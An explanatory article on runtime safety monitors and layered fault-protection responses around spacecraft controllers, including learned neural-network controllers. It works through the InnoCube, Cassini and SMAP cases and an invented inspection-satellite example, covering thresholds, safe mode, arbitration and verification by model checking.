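# Runtime safety monitors and shields around learned controllers, and conflicts between layered responses

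## What controllers, faults and safety layers are

A runtime safety layer is a mechanism, usually software, that checks a machine while it operates and overrides the program steering it when danger is near. Engineers have put such layers on spacecraft for decades, because nobody can step in when something breaks on a spacecraft that is out of radio contact. Some aircraft and road vehicles also carry them. More recently, research groups have begun to fly satellites with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training and which nobody can check line by line. A safety layer around the network limits the damage a bad command can do.

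A vehicle may have several safety layers, which are often built by different teams and use different signals. Each layer can work correctly on its own and still block or undo what another does.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors take measurements, and an estimator turns these into a state estimate, a best guess at where the vehicle is, how fast it is moving and which way it faces. The controller compares the estimate with a goal and computes a command. Actuators such as thrusters or motors carry out the command, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure again.

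InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that two German universities launched in January 2025, has a simple loop of this kind. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes its pointing software, which runs once a second. One module reads the gyroscope and adds up the measured turning rates to estimate which way the satellite faces. A second module compares this estimate with the commanded direction and computes torques for three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite one way by spinning up the other way. Fault-handling software runs alongside the loop in a separate module.

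The estimate can be wrong while the vehicle is fine. On 15 December 2025, the reported speed of one InnoCube wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute, but the satellite's attitude did not change. Djebko and colleagues attributed the jump to the measurement. A safety layer has only readings like these to rely on, so many monitors require persistence, meaning a set number of consecutive bad readings, before they signal.

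Larger vehicles nest control loops inside one another. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical stack in which a mission planner picks the tasks, a path planner sets waypoints, a trajectory layer turns these into positions or attitudes, and low-level control turns those into thrust or wheel speeds. A neural network can operate at any of these levels. Its level matters for safety because a protective layer that can only change waypoints cannot directly control torques or speeds at lower levels.

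### Learned controllers, and why proof is hard

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training rather than explicit rules. It is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The most common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the network issues commands in a simulator, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high scores more frequent. In training the controller for the InnoCube satellite, the reward rose as the satellite neared the target direction and fell when it rotated too fast. The last training run took a billion simulated one-second steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight.

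The trained network is usually small. Hobbs and colleagues give its usual size as two to six layers of 32 to 512 nodes, and note that it is typically fixed and deterministic, so the same input always yields the same command. The InnoCube satellite's network takes in 39 numbers, passes them through three layers of 64 nodes and outputs three wheel torques, with about 11,000 parameters in all. On 30 October 2025, an earlier version brought the satellite to within one degree of its target orientation in 114 seconds. Djebko and colleagues present this as the first success of a learned attitude controller in orbit.

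So the difficulty comes from the number of possible situations, rather than from randomness or sheer size. Ten values for each of 39 inputs already make 10³⁹ combinations. Most of them would never occur in flight, but nobody has a list of those that will. Good commands at two tested points also don't guarantee good commands at the points between them.

Rare events make this worse. Designers in commercial aviation must rule out catastrophic failures more likely than one in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites this as the standard that autonomous control has to meet there. Teams can also run fewer tests as the tests become more realistic. Before their orbital trial of a learned controller, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues ran thousands of tests in a textbook-level simulation, ten with the flight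 processor in the loop and eight with flight hardware.

Simulators also leave things out. In orbit, InnoCube's wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after power-up, a delay missing from the training simulator. The network handled the delay, which counts in its favor, but no number of runs in that simulator could have shown beforehand that it would.

A formal verification tool computes bounds on everything the network can output over a whole region of inputs, so one proof covers infinitely many cases without testing each input. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a yearly contest between such tools and still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The contest included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but for that network the tools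 only had to show that bounded changes to given pictures leave the label unchanged.

A safe controller needs a stronger property, one that holds in every state the vehicle may reach. One set of tasks in the contest did require this across an entire bounded state space, for control problems with two to six state dimensions and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another set uses 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks, individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The contest's tasks give a fair idea of what the methods can handle, though they don't set a hard limit.

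Proofs about a vehicle also get harder over longer periods, because each command from the controller changes the next state, which changes the next command. The bounds in the proof have to be recalculated at every step, and they tend to widen each time. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that formal methods are still limited to small state spaces and short time horizons, and are impractical for complex spacecraft control.

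The main argument for a runtime layer is that engineers can try to prove a small, simple program correct and let it veto the commands of a network they haven't proven correct. Hobbs and colleagues, in the 2022 tutorial, point out that this proof gets no harder as the controller gets more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. They caution that the proof is about a mathematical model of the vehicle and no longer holds if the real vehicle differs too much from that model. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller before they add a safety layer.

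### Faults, monitors and responses

A fault is a departure of a component or program from its intended function. A sensor freezing is a fault, and so is a learned controller steering into an obstacle, even though nothing has broken and the controller's parameters haven't changed since training. A vehicle can also be in danger with no fault on board, for instance because another object has moved into its path.

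A runtime monitor is a program that checks, during operation, whether a stated condition holds, and raises a signal when it does not. The response is the action the safety layer takes after the signal. A local response acts inside one subsystem, as when software restarts a sensor. A system-level response changes the state of the whole vehicle. The best-known example is safe mode, a minimal configuration meant to maintain power, temperature and radio contact until operators step in. NASA made the same distinction in the fault protection of Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini, classifying every automatic protection after launch as either "subsystem internal" or "system".

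Verification means establishing that a system meets its stated requirements. Engineers distinguish it from validation, which means checking whether those are the right requirements. For example, a team might prove that a satellite never comes within ten metres of another one, then find during validation that ten metres is too close because the other satellite has a twelve-metre antenna.

### Detecting danger, holding authority, acting

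A safety system detects danger, selects which component's commands the actuators execute, and issues a command of its own. Each of these three functions can fail separately.

An aircraft incident shows the difference between detecting a danger and having the authority to correct it. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a voice warning sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, watching from a second aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The warning system and the instructor had both detected the danger, but neither could control the student's jet. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system could, and it took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

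Hobbs and colleagues make the same division in their framework for satellites. In their terms, a watchdog only raises an alert, while a guardrail intervenes. In their orbital trial, the performance that a watchdog predicted for the learned controller began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the controller stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. Performance dropped because the vehicle was correctly turning away from the Sun to obey another rule. An alert of this kind does not specify what to do next.

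InnoCube's "Safety Cage" does all three jobs. Its monitor compares telemetry with limits set by operators, including a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second. If a value passes its limit, the cage takes control from the learned controller until an operator resets the system. The cage then sends no commands to the actuators, and after a while the wheels power down. This is a sound response on InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on each of its long sides and gains energy even while tumbling. It would not protect a satellite moving towards another one, because without thrust the satellite would keep its speed.

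A safety layer can also hand the vehicle to a simpler, trusted backup controller, or use a shield that blocks or replaces only the offending commands.

Spacecraft fault protection and runtime assurance developed separately. Engineers developed fault protection for hardware that breaks far from help. Runtime assurance is a family of methods for controllers too complex to prove safe, and it works by checking and overriding the controller during operation. Both fields place a monitor alongside the control loop and let it override the loop. Terminology varies even within runtime assurance, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) complain in *The Safety Filter* that neighbouring communities occasionally reinvent each other's ideas.

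### The running example: an inspection satellite

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A neural network flies a small inspection satellite toward a target satellite to photograph it. The inspector closes at 0.5 m/s, and its thrusters can brake at 0.02 m/s². It must never cross the keep-out surface, an imaginary boundary around the target.

A vehicle with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Here that is 0.25/0.04, or 6.25 metres, and the stop takes 25 seconds. Each second of delay before braking adds half a metre to the distance travelled.

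An inspector moving at full speed 5 metres from the surface has broken no rule yet. But even if it brakes fully from that moment, it will still be moving at about 0.22 m/s when it crosses the surface some 14 seconds later. Hsu and colleagues make the same point with a drone that has hit nothing so far but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A monitor that checks only whether the vehicle is outside the surface will therefore signal too late. It has to check speed and distance together, because at a distance d from the surface, the inspector can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2ad).

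All this treats the approach as motion along a straight line and ignores orbital dynamics. Real satellites in neighbouring orbits drift relative to each other. In the standard equations, which Hobbs and colleagues also use, an inspector at rest relative to its target stays at rest without thrust only if it is directly ahead of or behind the target along the orbit. For a 90-minute orbit, the speed-dependent term in these equations is about 0.0012 m/s² at 0.5 m/s, or 6 per cent of the braking deceleration. This is negligible over 25 seconds of braking, but not over hours of unpowered drift.

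The inspector carries three safety layers.

| Layer | What its monitor checks | Response | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor restart | Whether the sensor that measures distance to the target delivers plausible readings | Switches the sensor off and on again; no readings arrive meanwhile | Local |
| Collision override | Whether the inspector can still stop before the keep-out surface | Discards the network's command and brakes at full thrust | System-level, since it changes the motion of the whole vehicle |
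| Safe mode | Whether power, attitude and the main computer are in order | Turns the solar panels to the Sun, inhibits the thrusters and waits for operators | System-level |

A restart is used because it clears many sensor faults with little disruption, and full braking because it is the quickest way to lose speed. Safe mode inhibits the thrusters because a computer in doubtful condition might otherwise waste fuel or spin the vehicle. The table doesn't specify which response acts when two monitors signal at once. A rule that decides this is called arbitration, and the inspector doesn't have one yet.

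## How spacecraft layer their fault responses

The inspector's layers copy a pattern from planetary probes. A radio signal from Saturn takes more than an hour to reach Earth, so a probe there has to handle urgent faults without help. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives the example of a valve on Cassini, a Saturn orbiter from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). If the valve failed to close after a routine pressure increase in the fuel tanks, the pressure could become catastrophic before the first bad reading reached Earth.

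Operators handle faults that can wait. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of the laboratory's design practice, calls for an automatic response only where operators cannot practically step in, or where the spacecraft needs action within two weeks. Even after an automatic response, operators make the final diagnosis and return the spacecraft to normal operation.

### From a bad reading to an action

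Cassini had 192 electronic switches that fed power to its equipment. Each tripped, like a household circuit breaker, when the current through it looked too high. Cosmic rays sometimes upset the circuit that monitored the current, making a switch trip when nothing was wrong. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, counted 33 trips up to the time of writing. One, in May 2005, cut power to an oscillator in the radio system, and the operators briefly lost contact with the spacecraft.

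The operators could not stop the cosmic rays, so they wrote a new monitor and a set of responses. The monitor checks one switch per second. If it finds a switch tripped on three consecutive passes, it requests the response engineers chose beforehand for that switch. For the plasma spectrometer, the software logs the event, commands the switch off and turns on a replacement heater to keep the instrument warm. If one pass covers all 192 switches, the software takes 6.4 to 9.6 minutes to act, which is soon enough for an instrument that cools slowly.

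The software never works out why the switch tripped. Engineers usually do this diagnosis in advance by listing the faults that could produce a symptom and choosing a response that suits those faults. JPL asks that monitors locate a failure only as precisely as the spacecraft can isolate or correct it. If the only remedy is to swap a whole radio, the monitor doesn't need to identify which part inside it failed.

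NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) distinguishes the problems a monitor detects from their causes. An anomaly is unexpected performance, a failure is unacceptable performance, and a fault is the cause that explains a failure. This definition of "fault" is narrower than the usual one, which covers any departure from intended function. The handbook is an unapproved draft, marked on its cover as not to be used before approval, so its definitions are proposals rather than an agency standard.

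Some designs put more stages between a reading and the response. *Methodology for Designing Fault-Protection Software* (2006) describes the software of the comet probe Deep Impact, in which a monitor first produces a "raw opinion". This can become an opinion, then a symptom, then an alarm, and logic and timing conditions control its progress towards a response.

If a response fails, the software retries it or escalates to a more drastic one. In September 2007 a cosmic ray turned off Cassini's radio amplifier. According to Morgan, the amplifier's own fault protection went through three response cycles, and the spacecraft also swapped to its spare amplifier and entered safe mode.

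### Thresholds and persistence

A monitor's threshold is the value at which it counts a reading as bad. Threshold and persistence both trade false alarms against delay.

Suppose the inspector's distance sensor delivers one reading per second, and one reading in a thousand is badly wrong by chance. The inspector moves at 0.5 m/s.

| Persistence | Average time between false alarms | Distance covered before the signal, at worst |
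|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 17 minutes | 0.5 m |
| 2 readings | 12 days | 1.0 m |
| 3 readings | 32 years | 1.5 m |

Requiring one more reading makes false alarms a thousand times rarer and uses up another half a metre. This is a very good trade-off, but it depends on the errors being independent. A frozen sensor, or one with the Sun shining into it, gives many bad readings in a row, so requiring more readings does little to prevent false alarms in these cases. JPL therefore requires two independent detections at the same time where a false alarm would trigger a severe response, such as loss of the radio downlink or heavy use of fuel.

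The threshold must allow for the delay. The inspector needs 6.25 metres to stop, and with a persistence of three it may travel another 1.5 metres before the monitor signals, so the collision override must start counting at 7.75 metres. In general, for speed v, braking deceleration a and n readings spaced T seconds apart, the threshold distance is v²/(2a) + vnT. A wider margin can also make the override take over unnecessarily. If the neural network were going to start braking at 7 metres, it would stop in time, but the override would still take over.

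NASA's draft handbook calls the time available "time to criticality", meaning how long a failure's effects take to irrevocably compromise an objective. If the network flies straight at the target from 10 metres at full speed, the inspector has 7.5 seconds before even full braking would be too late. Waiting for three readings can take up to three of those seconds. A monitor for a battery that drains over hours can wait for many more readings before it responds.

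Engineers sometimes get these settings wrong on the ground. In January 1999 Cassini entered safe mode because an attitude-control parameter was too sensitive, a problem that Morgan says only flight experience could have revealed. JPL wants operators to be able to change thresholds without rewriting the flight software. It also recommends that telemetry include a "high water mark" showing how close each monitor has come to signalling, so that operators can correct a tight threshold before it causes a false alarm.

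Persistence can also set the order in which monitors respond. Morgan gives three reasons for it: to ignore brief disturbances, to allow for hardware still starting up, and to let another monitor detect the fault first. A system-level monitor with a long persistence count gives a subsystem time to repair itself.

### Hardware, subsystem, system and ground

The fastest protection is hardware, such as Cassini's power switches. It needs no working computer, which matters most when the power fails. Morgan points out that safe mode would not run in a vehicle-wide power loss, because the main computer would be down too. The weakness of this layer, as the cosmic-ray trips show, is that a circuit that acts on a single electrical quantity is unlikely to detect a false trip.

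The second layer is software inside a subsystem. JPL assigns a fault to this layer if the subsystem can recover without affecting any other subsystem's function or normal operation. Restarting the inspector's distance sensor meets this test only if nothing else needs the readings during the restart. The third layer, system fault protection, usually runs on the main computer. The last layer is the operators on the ground, who can turn individual monitors and responses on or off and recognise problems that nobody foresaw. On Cassini, however, sending them a message and receiving a reply took about three hours.

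European projects call the same activity fault detection, isolation and recovery, or FDIR, and often number its levels. Definitions vary between missions, but in a common version, level 0 covers faults that a unit corrects itself, such as a memory error. At level 1, software replaces a failed unit with its spare. Level 2 covers faults in a whole function, such as pointing, even though each unit may look healthy. Level 3 covers failure of the main computer. At level 4, hardware alarms on vital quantities such as battery voltage force the vehicle into safe mode.

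JPL divides faults by who is responsible for them, whereas the European numbering ranks them by how much of the vehicle they put in doubt. Hardware protection therefore has a different place in each scheme. In JPL's under-voltage sequence, the power hardware acts first and system software follows. In the European numbering, a low-voltage alarm ranks at the top because designers no longer count on the software at that point. ESA's *Generic AOCS/GNC FDIR* (2018), a study of attitude and orbit control, reviewed missions including Sentinel-2, Swarm and TanDEM-X and consolidated the main terms before setting out a common design method.

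### Safe mode

On a typical JPL spacecraft, safe mode stops the running command sequence, shuts off everything inessential, turns the vehicle to an attitude that keeps temperatures acceptable, and sets the radio to a known configuration. The spacecraft should be able to stay in this state for about two weeks. If these aims conflict, JPL puts hardware safety first, the ability to receive commands second, and the ability to transmit third, since a spacecraft that can receive but not transmit can still, in principle, be repaired.

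The draft handbook describes safing as a change of goal, in which the vehicle gives up some objectives to preserve its assets. According to the handbook, designers should show that safe mode protects the vehicle from conditions such as loss of power or attitude whatever the cause, even if they cannot think of a fault that would produce them. It also repeats a rule from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that the fault which triggered safe mode must not make safe mode itself unsafe. For example, if a broken Sun sensor sends a satellite into safe mode, the satellite needs another way to find the Sun.

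The faults that trigger safe mode may differ from the ones it was meant for. Morgan lists six times Cassini entered safe mode between 1998 and 2010. Operators caused two by leaving something out of a command sequence, cosmic rays caused two, an oversensitive parameter caused one, and a misalignment between two star sensors caused one. None was caused by a permanently broken part. JPL's practice does not require fault protection to guard against operator errors. Safe mode helped anyway because it is a general response that brings the spacecraft to a known state and does not depend on a correct diagnosis.

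Recovering from safe mode takes time, however. Once Cassini was orbiting Saturn, it needed three course corrections per orbit, and a two-week recovery could have put it off its planned path. In safe mode it sent 5 bits per second, so one kilobyte took about 27 minutes. The team added a response that runs one hour after safe mode begins and switches to the high-gain antenna, which raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second and cut the time per kilobyte to about four seconds.

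### Critical events

Some manoeuvres are more dangerous to stop than to finish. Cassini had to fire its engine on arrival to slow down enough for Saturn's gravity to capture it. If safe mode had cut off the engine early and left it off, the spacecraft could have flown past the planet with no second chance. JPL calls such manoeuvres critical events. Fault responses must ensure that the event is completed, and this takes priority over spacecraft safety, which usually comes first, until the event is complete. The draft handbook calls this behaviour "fail-operational", in contrast to "fail-safe", and lists launch, orbit insertion, flybys and docking as examples of critical events.

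The reversal changes how responses treat commands already running. When a fault response stops an ordinary sequence, the spacecraft never restarts it without the operators. A critical sequence pauses until the response finishes, then continues. Operators may also turn off certain monitors beforehand so that a false reading can't interrupt the event. Normally, a response triggered when there is no fault must not endanger the spacecraft or mission. JPL makes this only a goal during critical events, because a needless restart at any point in an orbit-insertion burn would do harm.

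The inspector's 25 seconds of braking are critical, because if any response cuts the thrusters halfway through, the inspector still moves towards the target at 0.25 m/s. Photographing the target is not critical, since the inspector can try again later.

### Rules that keep the layers apart

Designers reduce clashes between layers mainly by controlling when each one acts. Where possible, responses run in order of increasing severity, which usually puts local repair before a system-level response. The software then has to wait long enough to see whether the repair worked. JPL's practice requires responses to account for components' warm-up time. It also requires monitors to tolerate odd readings after a reconfiguration, by temporarily relaxing their thresholds if necessary. Otherwise a spare sensor that is still warming up would look broken and trigger the next response.

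System-level responses usually run one at a time because JPL assumes that a second fault won't occur until the response to the first has ended. Morgan adds that the design treats further detections during a response as symptoms of the original fault. This is usually sensible, because one short circuit can set off a dozen monitors. But if an unrelated fault occurs during a response, the software will wrongly treat it as a symptom of the first. JPL makes recovery from several independent faults a goal, not a requirement. According to a more recent JPL research project, current systems are still traditionally designed for single faults.

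When two fault responses conflict, designers need a ranking. JPL's guidelines for response designers put critical functions first, then performance and consumables such as fuel, then the smallest disruption to planned activities, and finally easy recovery for operators. The spacecraft needs this ranking as an explicit arbitration rule, but the guidelines are too general to decide between many pairs of responses.

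Retries need a limit because a false alarm could otherwise keep a response running forever. Morgan describes JPL's responses as self-limiting, meaning that each one eventually switches itself off after its last step. Engineers can also verify this property by model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a model. The one exception is the response to a loss of commands from Earth, which repeats until a command arrives because a spacecraft that remains unable to receive commands is lost anyway.

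Escalation also depends on the vehicle having a working spare and being able to switch to it. JPL assumes that the hardware design stops a failure from spreading to the spare or blocking the switch, but it also reports numerous cases in which supposedly redundant systems failed to transfer to the backup.

### An under-voltage case

Cassini ran on three generators that turned the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. Morgan works through what happens if one of them short-circuits.

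The power subsystem detects that the voltage has stayed below its threshold for the persistence time. It has not yet identified the faulty generator, so it isolates all three from one another with diodes, which let current flow in only one direction. It turns off all non-essential equipment, brings the voltage back under control and powers up the essential devices, including the main computer, without losing critical memory at any point. It also sets three status flags, one per generator, to report the under-voltage to the system layer.

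Once the main computer is running again, system fault protection receives the flags and checks each generator. Its under-voltage response reconnects the ones that work, clears their flags and starts safe mode. An hour later, the added antenna response raises the data rate, and the operators can look into the cause. The fastest layer acts on the least information, and each later layer corrects the overly broad actions of the one before. The handover depends on the flags, because if they were lost after the power subsystem shed its loads, the system layer would have no record of why the spacecraft was half switched off.

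If the power loss has also damaged the radio receiver, commands from Earth no longer get through. A timer that normally resets with every command then runs down over several days. When it reaches zero, the command-loss response runs safe mode again and waits 15 hours for the operators to make contact. It then swaps parts of the radio system or changes the antenna and attitude, waiting five to seven hours after each group of changes. After about five days and 20 hours, it switches to the second main computer, which starts the series again.

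An inspector needs the same chain, but with far shorter waits when it is near its target. McDonald and Lightsey's *Fault Management in Small Satellites* draws on two missions, Lunar Flashlight and ARMADILLO. Its recommendations include under-voltage lock-out, which keeps equipment off while the voltage is too low, and rules for how faults interact.

### Fault protection inside control design

Robert Rasmussen, an engineer at JPL, objected to treating fault protection as a separate collection of monitors and responses. JPL's *Publications* lists his paper "GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals" (GN&C is guidance, navigation and control) as a February 2008 conference contribution. noodley (2011), a reader, summarizes the main steps of its argument in *GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals Notes*.

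Rasmussen argues that a control system should base its decisions on its objectives, a model of how the vehicle behaves, and its knowledge of the vehicle's state. Most fault monitors lack objectives. They apply fixed rules that engineers wrote for certain conditions, and these rules can do harm once conditions change. Cassini's original safe mode illustrates this more general argument. Its two-week wait suited the cruise to Saturn but not the orbital tour, and the response included no representation of the planned path.

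Rasmussen also distinguishes faults from variations, which are changes the design already accommodates. A better design can turn some faults into variations. Suppose one of the inspector's thrusters weakens and braking drops from 0.02 to 0.018 m/s². A controller with a fixed model starts braking at 6.25 metres and crosses the keep-out surface, but one that keeps estimating its own thrust starts at 6.94 metres and stops in time, so no fault response is needed.

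Rasmussen concludes that a fault response is just another control action, and that engineers should test whether the vehicle still meets its objectives, whatever state it is in. Testing only whether a given error triggers a given response does not show this. Kitchen Soap's *Fault Tolerance and Protection* summarizes the same advice as "test behavior, not reflexes". Faults should be handled as locally as possible, but if a local repair prevents an objective from being met, the system has to report this to a higher level, where the decision is made.

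But projects have often added monitors and responses late, once the normal functions were in place, and this has been expensive. *NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop Results* describes a study of five missions, four of which had significant overruns because their teams had underestimated the complexity and support needs of fault management. The draft handbook warns that fault management cannot wait until the rest of the system is defined. It adds that inheriting fault software from a more complex mission can make things worse, because teams must then prove that the parts they don't need can never run.

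This evidence supports designing fault protection early. It doesn't settle Rasmussen's stronger claim that fault protection should be part of control itself, because the overruns measure only cost, and a team can also design a separate safety layer from the first day. A separate monitor with its own sensor and logic still works when the controller's model is wrong, an advantage that integration gives up. Rasmussen partly accepts this, since he allows for a supervisor that handles faults in the control system itself, for example by moving it to backup hardware.

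Full integration is hard to achieve with a neural network in control, because engineers can't read an explicit objective or model out of its parameters. They have little choice but to put protection around it, and Rasmussen's criticism then applies to the protective layers. The inspector's collision override has an explicit purpose and uses speed, distance and braking power. The sensor restart checks only whether the readings are plausible, so it would run the same way at 7 metres from the target as at 200 metres.

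## How those responses are verified, and on what assumptions

Whether the inspector's sensor restart is safe depends on what the rest of the vehicle is doing, but the restart would pass a test on its own at any distance from the target. Engineers therefore have to verify responses in combination and in different situations. Savarino, Fitz and colleagues (2015) write in *Fault Management Architectures and the Challenges of Providing Software Assurance* that analysts in NASA's independent verification programme approach this by asking whether the software does what it should, whether it does anything it shouldn't, and whether it responds as expected under adverse conditions.

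Analysts checked whether the Curiosity rover would always wake from its nightly sleep in a safe configuration. They reviewed the requirements, design, code and test records, and raised only minor issues. Such a review depends on what the reviewers notice, so engineers also use more systematic methods.

### Listing what can fail

In a failure-mode analysis, engineers go through the vehicle part by part and write down how each part can fail, how that affects the vehicle, how the software would detect it, and which response follows. The inspector's distance sensor, for example, could go silent, freeze, or read two metres too long. Its plausibility monitor would catch the silence and probably the freeze. The analysis shows that no layer covers the constant two-metre error, because the readings look plausible and would make the collision override brake two metres late.

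A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose the inspector crosses the keep-out surface only if the neural network brakes too late and the override also fails. The override fails if its distance readings are wrong or its software has stopped. If the network brakes too late on one approach in 100, and each of the override's two faults occurs on one approach in 1,000, the inspector crosses the surface about once in 50,000 approaches.

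This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the network uses the same distance sensor as the override, one bad reading can mislead both. A crossing then happens about once in 1,000 approaches, fifty times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

Engineers have usually drawn up these analyses by hand, separately from the main design. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, from August 2026, describes a way to generate them from the design. The test case was HelioSwarm, a mission in which one hub and eight small satellites will study the solar wind. The contractor Qualtech Systems described the satellites' subsystems and the top-level requirements in SysML v2, a standard language for modelling a system's parts and behaviour. Its software translated this description into a failure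 model, which designers used to generate failure-mode tables, fault trees and suggestions for where to put sensors.

Engineers can repeat such an analysis whenever the design changes, which should help keep the analysis and the design consistent. NASA presents lower cost as a possible benefit but gives no measured saving. The demonstration used early design information, so it is not evidence of how well the method works on finished flight software.

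### Causing faults on purpose

In a fault-injection test, engineers run the software against a simulator or real hardware, deliberately cause a fault, and check that the vehicle ends up in an acceptable state. For the inspector, they might freeze the distance reading halfway through an approach.

The number of cases grows quickly once faults can coincide. Cassini's 192 power switches allow 192 single trips but 18,336 pairs, and the two trips in a pair can come in either order with any delay between them. Time on test benches with flight hardware is also limited, because the benches run in real time and several teams usually need them. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how one team handled these limits before its software flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The team ran a wide range of variations on simple simulators, where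 it found and fixed 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months. It used the most realistic benches only for normal scenarios and certain performance and timing tests.

JPL is now building a simulation for faults that overlap. In *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025) note that spare components often let a spacecraft survive more than the single fault its designers assumed. Their simulator models an attitude-control system with redundant sensors and actuators, and users can inject their own faults into it. A diagnosis program called MONSID runs alongside it, comparing the readings with a model of the hardware. When the two don't match, MONSID leaves out the equations for one component at a time. If the remaining equations fit the readings, that component may be faulty.

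Another program then checks whether enough working components remain to control the vehicle. If so, the vehicle continues with reduced performance instead of entering safe mode unnecessarily. Fesq and colleagues describe this as a baseline for handling several simultaneous faults and have shown it only in simulation. The diagnosis also needs an accurate hardware model, which takes work to build. *Towards a Fault Management Analysis Tool for Model Centric Systems* (Kolcio, Prather and colleagues) aims to speed this up by using system models that engineers already make.

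### Searching every state of a model

Peng, Lu and colleagues point out in *Formal Specification and Quantitative Analysis of a Constellation of Navigation Satellites* (2014) that testing and simulation cover only a small subset of the possible scenarios and tend to focus on the most probable faults. Model checking covers every state of a finite model, so it finds an improbable sequence as readily as a common one.

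A toy model of the inspector shows how this works. Its collision monitor triggers full braking, and its power monitor triggers safe mode, which inhibits the thrusters. The model leaves out exact distances and voltages. The inspector is approaching, braking, stopped or across the keep-out surface, and its power status is normal, low or safe mode. This gives 12 combinations, with five possible moves between them.

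| Move | When it can happen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collision monitor signals | Approaching, not in safe mode | Braking starts |
| Braking finishes | Braking, not in safe mode | The inspector is stopped |
| Power monitor signals | Power normal | Power is low |
| Safe mode starts | Power low | The thrusters are off |
| Inspector drifts on | Approaching or braking, in safe mode | The inspector crosses the surface |

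Both responses pass when engineers test them separately. With normal power, the inspector brakes and stops. With low power, an inspector that has already stopped enters safe mode.

The model checker starts with the inspector approaching on normal power and tries every possible move. It does the same from each new state until it finds no more new states. In one three-move sequence, the power monitor signals, safe mode starts, and the inspector drifts across the surface. The model checker reports this sequence, called a counterexample, to the engineers.

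In the original model, the moves could happen in six sequences, three of which ended in a crossing. Suppose the engineers then forbid safe mode during the approach. The checker finds another crossing, this time in four moves: braking starts, the power monitor signals, safe mode cuts off the thrusters, and the inspector drifts on. If the engineers allow safe mode only after the inspector has stopped, the search reaches seven states, none of which is a crossing.

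The proof for the corrected model does not cover timing. If power drops 100 metres from the surface, the inspector coasts for 187.5 seconds before it has to brake, then brakes for 25 seconds. Safe mode therefore starts about three and a half minutes after the drop, when a battery with three minutes left would be empty. The model still satisfies the rule "whenever power is low, safe mode eventually starts", because "eventually" has no deadline. Some model checkers can track time, but adding clocks increases the number of states.

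The main limit on model checking is the number of states. Thirty components that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations, so engineers must leave detail out of the model. *Validating Requirements for Fault Tolerant Systems Using Model Checking* reports an exhaustive search of a model of a fault-tolerant spacecraft controller. The search was possible only after the model's developers had removed detail irrelevant to the requirements, which left a partial specification.

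### From the model to the flight software

A proof about a model helps only if the flight software behaves like the model. *Model-checking for validation of a fault protection system* (Feather, Fickas and Razermera-Mamy, 2001) examines a general-purpose engine that runs whichever fault responses a particular spacecraft needs. This was a favourable case because the engine's designers had already specified it and the responses as state machines, which are diagrams of states and the moves between them. Feather and colleagues modelled the engine together with its surroundings and checked key requirements. According to the University of Oregon (2005), the state machine in the model checker was exactly the one in the generated code, which removes one opportunity for the model and the program to differ.

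A team from JPL and the European Southern Observatory later built a SysML model of part of the fault protection for SMAP, a NASA satellite that measures soil moisture. Designers had traditionally worked on each response individually because people could not think through every combination. On SMAP, responses wait in a queue ordered from highest to lowest priority. Rules determine whether the first response may start or must go back into the queue. Each response can have several tiers of increasingly different repairs, and the monitor must signal again before the next tier begins.

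The model included these responses along with the error monitors, the vehicle's modes and devices such as a reaction wheel. According to Tech Briefs, engineers could inject several faults into the model and watch the responses interact, then convert the model to Java for a model checker. For example, the team could check the rule that the receiver should be on and the transmitter off during ascent.

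Simulation exposed mistakes in translating the design into the model. The first model-checking runs took days to cover a small subset of the system, so the team restructured the model and added conditions to most of its transitions. Checking a model with many such conditions was about 5,000 times faster than checking one with few, even though the first model was three times as large. The team still had to show that the Java code in the checker agreed with the flight software.

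The Remote Agent, the program that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during a two-day experiment in May 1999, shows both what a model checker can find and how a gap in coverage can matter. Its executive ran many tasks at once. A task that needed the camera on had to lock that setting in a table so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background process served as a runtime monitor, comparing the table with the actual state of the spacecraft. If a locked setting no longer held, the monitor's required response was to start a recovery and stop the tasks that relied on the setting.

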